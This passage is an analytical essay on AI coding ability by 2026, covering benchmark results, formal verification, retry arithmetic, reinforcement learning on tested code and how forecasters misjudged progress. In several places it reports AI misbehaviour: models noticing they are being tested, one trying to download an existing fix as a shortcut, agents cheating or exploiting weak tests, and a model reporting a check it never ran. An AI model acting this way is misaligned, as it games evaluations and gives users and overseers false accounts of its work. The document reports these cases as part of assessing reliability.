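Senior SWE-Bench introduced the same two measures in July 2026. Its basic solve rate requires a working solution, while its "tasteful" solve rate also requires code that fits the project and isn't bloated, as judged mainly by a panel of two AI models. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 had the best tasteful scores on both pass@3 and pass^3. With a single attempt, Fable 5 tied with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 34.7% (33 of 95 tasks).

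Together, the three models solved 55 tasks, but all three solved only 13 of them. That number would have been about 4 if their successes had been unrelated, and 33 if the models had been equally good at the same things. So a customer's choice of model still makes a big difference to whether a particular job succeeds. By late 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had raised the best tasteful score to 39.3%, and 61.8% of its solutions worked.

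The best models succeed on easier tasks most of the time, but not always. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular web framework, tests each model on its coding tasks in a total of 63 runs. Opus 5 succeeded in 58 of them. A few weeks later, Ruby on Rails reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had completed around 95% of the tasks in preliminary runs but did worse in the official run, which the project attributed to bad luck.

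Aich, a researcher at Snorkel AI, found that Fable 5.1 often reached a mostly correct solution but failed at the last step, for example by reporting a check that it hadn't run. Fixing this might take much less work than teaching the model something new. Until it is fixed, a user who can't program has to rely on the model's report. In Snorkel AI's analysis of Opus 5, the model failed about four in ten attempts at a set of difficult tasks. Faulty inference caused 35% of those failures, while problems with tools caused 10%.

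Reliability has also become harder to measure because models recognize when they are being tested. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reports signs of this in 49% of Fable 5's trials and 16.7% of Opus 4.8's. In one trial, Fable 5 wrote that the task looked like a change the project had already made, then checked whether it could download the original, a shortcut that doesn't exist when a customer asks for a program nobody has written. Snorkel AI responded by restricting internet access and excluding tasks on which a model had cheated successfully.

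### What a proof can guarantee

Marcus suggested in 2022 that program verification might eventually help, but wrote that deep learning did not yet have the tools for writing verifiable code and that Musk would probably need somebody to solve that problem to win. Formal verification is the only known way to show that a program of this size is free of a given kind of bug, because a proof covers every possible input.

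To verify a program, someone first writes a specification in logic. A programmer or a model then writes the code and a proof that the code satisfies the specification, and a proof checker accepts or rejects the proof. In Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver constructs much of the proof, and the author adds hints, such as a statement that stays true each time a loop repeats. Lean usually requires the author to write more of the proof. All three are attractive for AI because the checker rejects wrong proofs, so even a model that often makes mistakes can produce verified code.

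A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification may leave out something the program needs to do. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that no item in the output be larger than the one after it. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and a proof checker will accept the proof. The specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the items in the input. Most programmers would notice that omission, but a missing requirement is much harder to see in a payroll system with hundreds of rules. A proof also relies on assumptions about everything around the program, such as the processor, and doesn't cover speed or ease of use unless the specification does.

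Human experts have shown how strong the guarantee can be. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues proved that CompCert, his C compiler, produces programs that behave as the source code prescribes. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested C compilers with random programs and found bugs in every one. In CompCert, they found errors only in parts that the proof didn't cover, and they found no wrong translations by the verified parts in about six years of processor time.

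The other famous example is seL4, the core of an operating system. It had about 8,700 lines of C, slightly below Marcus's threshold, when Gerwin Klein and his colleagues announced their proof in 2009. Testing had found 16 defects in the C code, and the verification found another 144, or about 17 per 1,000 lines, even though the specialists who wrote the code knew that others would try to prove it correct. The proof took around 20 person-years, including time spent developing methods and tools that later projects could reuse. It depended on the compiler and the hardware working correctly, though later work removed the need to trust the compiler.

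Models can already write verified code, but the published results mostly cover single functions. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof. They succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The differences partly reflect how much each tool automates, and the problems weren't the same in all three languages.

*VERINA* (2025) tested code, specifications and proofs separately on 189 programming problems in Lean. With one attempt at each, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote correct code for 61.4% of the problems and an accurate, complete specification for 51.0%, but a valid proof for only 3.6%. The models of late 2026 are far stronger, so these scores are weak evidence of what they can prove. The scores are also weak evidence of performance on programs of 10,000 lines, where most of the difficulty is in finding properties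 that hold across the whole program and that every function preserves.

Better proofs would not fix a bad specification. If the customer can't read logic and the AI translates the request, the AI can misunderstand what the customer wants and then prove that the program meets the wrong specification, and a checker would accept that proof. The customer would find the mistake by using the program, as with unverified software.

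## Why the forecasts missed

Most skeptics described the models of 2021 to 2023 accurately. Many of their forecasts went wrong because they assumed that later models would still write each program in one go, learn only by imitating existing code, and get a single attempt using little compute.

### How retries stop errors from piling up

Suppose a program takes n steps, and a model gets each one right with probability p. If the model writes everything in one pass, its chance of making no mistake is

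p^n

If a model has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and errors are independent, it has a 0.7% chance of completing 500 steps without an error. The same arithmetic explains why success rates fell steeply in OpenAI's 2021 experiment as more operations were chained together.

Now suppose the model can check each step and redo it if it was wrong, up to k times in all. If the check is perfect and the tries are independent, a step fails only when all k tries fail, so the chance of finishing the program is

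(1 − (1 − p)^k)^n

With up to three tries, a step fails once in a million times, and the chance that all 500 steps succeed is 99.95%. The model is no more accurate on each try than before, and it needs only about 505 tries on average instead of 500. Even a model that fails half its tries would finish all 500 steps 99% of the time if it had up to 16 tries per step.

Real projects break the assumptions behind this formula, and small departures matter a lot. These are invented cases, all with 500 steps and a 99% success rate per try:

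| Situation | Chance that all 500 steps are right |
|---|---|
| One pass, no checks | 0.7% |
| Three tries, perfect check | 99.95% |
| Three tries, check misses one error in ten | 60% |
| Three tries, check misses half the errors | 8% |
| Three tries, perfect check, but the model always fails on one step in 1,000 | 61% |

Tests often miss errors, and agents may exploit this. CAIS hid the projects' histories and blocked GitHub's addresses to stop agents from copying fixes in SWE-bench Pro, but warned that this might not close every loophole.

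Repeated mistakes are just as damaging, because trying again doesn't help if the model makes the same error. For example, all of Carlini's agents got stuck on one bug in their compiler.

When a model finds an error late, it may have to redo all the work built on that error. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, noticed only at the last step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. Another task allowed a limited number of queries to a function. The model used up most of them with a script that didn't print the results, and it couldn't recover those queries by retrying.

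Models also make fewer mistakes per step than they used to, and small gains in accuracy let them finish much longer jobs. Without retries, a model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a 69-step job. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of finishing a job of 693 steps, about ten times as long.

METR's measure of progress is also based on task length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's time horizon as the length of the tasks, in human working time, that it completes with a given probability, such as 50%. Comparing horizons on different kinds of work provides the best evidence that checking matters. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimates that the 50% horizon is around 20 times longer on software tasks with results that are cheap and easy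 to check than on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be about 4 times longer. On randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies, he thinks the horizon is half or a third as long as on METR's.

By these estimates, the same models can handle tasks 40 to 60 times longer when the results are easy to check than in a company's ordinary work. The estimates are one person's rough judgment, and easily checked tasks may also be easier for other reasons. But a gap this large would explain why agents could rebuild a 16,000-line toolkit against visible tests but fail at modest extensions described only in prose.

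### Training on code that a test can check

Codex was trained to imitate existing code. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a model instead writes several programs for the same problem, an automatic check runs them, and training makes the model more likely to produce the ones that passed.

A common version is called GRPO, for group relative policy optimization. It gives each attempt a score

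A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group. If two of eight programs pass and a pass earns 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each passing program scores +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. The training procedure then raises the probability of the tokens in the passing programs and lowers it for the others.

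Code suits this method because running a test suite takes little compute and requires no human judge, and public repositories contain a very large number of programs with tests. There is no equivalent way to check a marketing brochure. In *The State Of LLMs 2025*, Raschka (2025) describes 2025 as the year of this kind of training. He writes that at the start of that year, making models bigger still worked but hadn't really changed how they behaved in practice, except for OpenAI's o1.

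If all eight programs fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a model that sometimes succeeds, as Codex already did in 2021. A skeptic who looked at its score with one attempt saw a weak programmer, but its much higher score with a hundred attempts suggested how much it could improve if training made its rare successes common.

The effect of reinforcement learning is hard to separate from the effect of scale because companies usually increase both at once. The closest to a clean comparison is between V3 and R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek built from the same base model. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 had a Codeforces rating of 1134, while R1, which received far more reinforcement learning, had a rating of 2029. Model size can't explain the gain of almost 900 points, but some of it may come from R1's much longer reasoning during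 the test rather than from its training.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability by giving models trained with it and the original models many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when both had a large number. This suggests that the training mostly taught models to find reliably what they could already find occasionally. The result fits what the skeptics said about models depending on their data, but it doesn't make their forecasts right, because a programmer who needs working code benefits whether training adds new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable.

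The method may also explain some of the remaining weaknesses. Learning from tests does little to teach a model to write readable code or handle cases that no test covers, and maintainers' reviews and hidden tests revealed both problems in agents' code.

### What an attempt costs

In 2021, Copilot had to show its suggestion while the programmer was still typing. Researchers gave Codex many attempts, but each one started from scratch. Davis's calculation for 200-line programs assumed the same method.

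By 2026, METR was giving Claude Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 16 million. The gotree rebuild and Carlini's compiler cost more than anyone would have spent on an autocomplete suggestion, but little compared with paying a programmer for the weeks or months such jobs would take.

Falling prices made large budgets practical. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance typically falls by a factor of about 10 per year. At that rate, something that cost $1,000 in 2022 would cost 10 cents in 2026. A forecast that dismissed a method in 2022 as too expensive would still hold in 2026 only if the method were too expensive at a ten-thousandth of the price.

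A higher token limit doesn't always help. When METR raised Opus 4.5's token limit in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, the model's time horizon barely changed. Extra computation is most useful when the agent can find out what is still wrong, which was difficult on ProgramBench.

### Snapshots and reputations

Forecasters made a simpler mistake when they treated a model's current score as a guide to its limits. In *Review of past predictions*, Marcus found his predictions for 2024 almost entirely right, since the field was still full of models at the level of GPT-4. He allowed a "possible asterisk" for o3, which excelled at programming contests and which OpenAI had announced in December but not yet released. In *‘Not on the Best Path’*, an interview with Hoffmann, he said that language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns".

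Experts made the same mistake with much more information. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on a survey from 20 November to 20 December 2025, half a year after Zheng and colleagues published LiveCodeBench Pro. The median expert predicted that the best score on the benchmark's hard problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached the level predicted for 2030 soon after the survey closed.

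The set had only 15 problems, so 14% means about two and 33% means five. A reader pointed out that when the question was asked, four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2's score of 33% was well above the 7% each of those models had scored, but it was only two problems more than they had solved between them. The panel still underestimated progress, but its error was this large partly because the benchmark was tiny.

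A benchmark's reputation for difficulty can be as misleading as a low score. Like Barnett with MATH, some forecasters went by the reputation of Cybench, a set of problems from professional security contests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey in which 421 people forecast the best scores at the end of 2025:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
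|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

Epoch AI suspects, based on reasons given by a few dozen respondents, that they underestimated Cybench scores partly because they thought of the benchmark as hard instead of extending its trend. Some also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking. Their forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were slightly too optimistic. Claude Opus 4.8 had passed 88% on that benchmark by June 2026.

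Extending a trend works only if the forecaster has measured the right trend. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* quotes a retrospective on two well-known forecasts by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computation, but they assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the true figure was 200% according to the retrospective. Over four years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by about 3 and the second by 81. Cotra's estimate came mainly from one paper about a single image-recognition task.

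### Did skeptics do worse than other forecasters?

The skeptical forecasts underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks. In 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament, some of them experts in a relevant field and others "superforecasters", who have excellent records at predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with four later AI results, three on benchmarks and one at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters, who were more skeptical about AI, had given these results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts had given them 24.6%. For the gold-level performance at the Olympiad, the superforecasters had given 2.3% and the experts 8.6%.

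None of the four results was about code, and both groups were too pessimistic. Across all 38 settled questions, on subjects from weapons to climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend.

Optimists did worse when they made claims about AI in general. In 2024, the programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as AI that proves theorems in a proof assistant as well as he does, or "codes like Taelin". *2025 in AI predictions* graded his prediction false and found that most of the forecasts it checked for 2025 had overestimated AI. People who make striking predictions about the next year or two tend to expect a lot, so this sample probably exaggerates how often optimists are wrong. Welsh's optimistic 2023 forecast had no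 deadline and is as hard to score as Yellin's.

Daniel Kokotajlo's scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, from August 2021, is the best-known optimistic forecast of the period. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of its predictions for 2022 to 2024. By the yearly counts, 19 were right, 9 were partly right or ambiguous, and 7 were wrong. The wrong ones were 2 of the 19 predictions for 2022 and 2023, and 5 of the 16 for 2024. Kokotajlo told Asterisk, in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that his method had worked better than he expected.

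Like the skeptics, he sometimes underestimated AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in late 2022, while his scenario had put this in 2025. But he also expected a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen. The scenario covered politics, chips and revenue as well as what models could do, so its overall score is weak evidence about forecasts of code models.

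In the survey of 421 forecasters, those who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

### Marcus's reply: the tools are symbolic

Marcus sees coding agents as proof that he was right. After the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked in March 2026, he called the agent "the biggest advance in AI since the LLM" in a piece with that title. He argued that it is "neurosymbolic", meaning that it combines a neural network with the explicit rules of classical AI. He pointed to a 3,167-line piece of ordinary code at its center, with 486 branch points nested up to 12 levels deep. In his view, Claude Code is better because of this design rather than scaling, and Anthropic had taken the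 approach he had been recommending to the field for 25 years. A panelist at the World Science Festival argued similarly that most recent progress had come from the harness (the software around the model) and that "that harness is really symbolic AI".

This is partly right, because compilers, interpreters and test suites follow exact rules, and retries would achieve little without them. Results from Gundlach and colleagues also give Marcus some support. Across 18 models on a public leaderboard, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in performance at a given price than the choice of model did. In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold made the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper.

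Their data mostly compare scaffolds built for one benchmark with a single general-purpose scaffold. The results show that some scaffolds suit a task much better than others, but because the general-purpose scaffold already lets models write and run Python, they don't measure how much models gain from having tools at all. On one benchmark, the same change of scaffold helped some models and hurt others, which is hard to explain if an agent's capability comes from good rules.

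METR tested Marcus's explanation more directly, although the study wasn't a reply to him. One of its researchers ran Claude Opus 4.5 both in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The researcher repeated the comparison on many random resamplings of the data to allow for luck in the choice of tasks, and Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of them. GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex beat the same model in Triframe, another of METR's scaffolds, in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

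*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* sides with Marcus on this point, arguing that much of the recent gain came from Claude Code and Codex and that METR's scaffold was almost certainly worse. A reply under the post pointed out that METR had tested both products. That test was limited because METR's versions of the two agents were a bit rough and people normally use both products interactively. GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although no user was present to respond.

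Datacurve tested different models on DeepSWE with the same scaffold, and the scores still differed widely, so the rules in the scaffold can't account for that difference.

METR's result counts against Marcus's stronger claim that the elaborate rules in Claude Code made the difference. It doesn't show that agents could do without conventional software, because ReAct still gives the model a loop and a command line. But if a loop and an interpreter are enough to make a system neurosymbolic, the label also fits AlphaCode, which ran its programs on sample inputs in February 2022, months before Marcus wrote to Musk. The label is then too broad to explain why agents became so much better afterward.

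Marcus's forecast of what AI would be unable to do in 2029 wasn't limited to pure language models. An agent that reliably wrote 10,000 lines of flawless code would prove that forecast wrong even if half the agent were classical AI. Such a hybrid would be consistent with his other claim, that the field would have to move beyond its heavy dependence on deep learning to get there.

### Who changed their minds

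Marcus has changed his opinion of the tools more than his theory. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he called Claude Code "genuinely impressive" but wrote that it still makes plenty of mistakes and can't be trusted. The same post describes a Tufts University study in which a hybrid system solved a block-moving puzzle 95% of the time, against 34% for the best purely neural robot model. This is good evidence that explicit planning helps on such puzzles. But the researchers built their hybrid to solve them, and Marcus noted that a general system would have to work out what each new task needs.

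Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people confuse high performance on benchmarks, which can often be gamed, with flexibility in the real world. The faulty tests and copied fixes in SWE-bench Pro support this objection, but features that nobody had built before are much harder to fake.

Barnett changed his mind, and Meyer partly changed his. The researcher at Redwood revised his view in the same direction. He concluded from his error about easily checked software that progress in 2026 would be faster than he had thought.

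Some programmers who use the tools every day remain unimpressed. In *Claude Code*, a discussion on the Python community's forum, one developer called language models "dumb as rock" and wrote that he thought of them as a buggy "super" compiler. He gets the best results by working in small steps, reviewing the code and testing each step. This method can produce reliable work even from an unreliable model, because the user can catch a failed step and retry it.

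In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt (2025), a programmer, defends the hypothesis that language models are "glorified autocomplete", but adds that about 90% of human thinking is too. He thinks the models lack the unconscious search that produces new ideas. He argues that because GPT-3 has 96 layers, it can't solve a problem that needs more than 96 steps for a single token, and that a model can't take back a token once it has written it. He bases this on his own work with models on real coding problems, and says he is guessing.

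The limit per token is real, but it doesn't apply to a whole task, because an agent can write down an intermediate result, run a program that takes a billion steps, and delete a file that turned out to be wrong. Lunt partly expected this. He predicted that by the end of 2027, AI would stay on task much longer, especially on simple and well-specified work, because coding platforms would let it test what it was building. He also predicted that it would not outperform most programmers by then.
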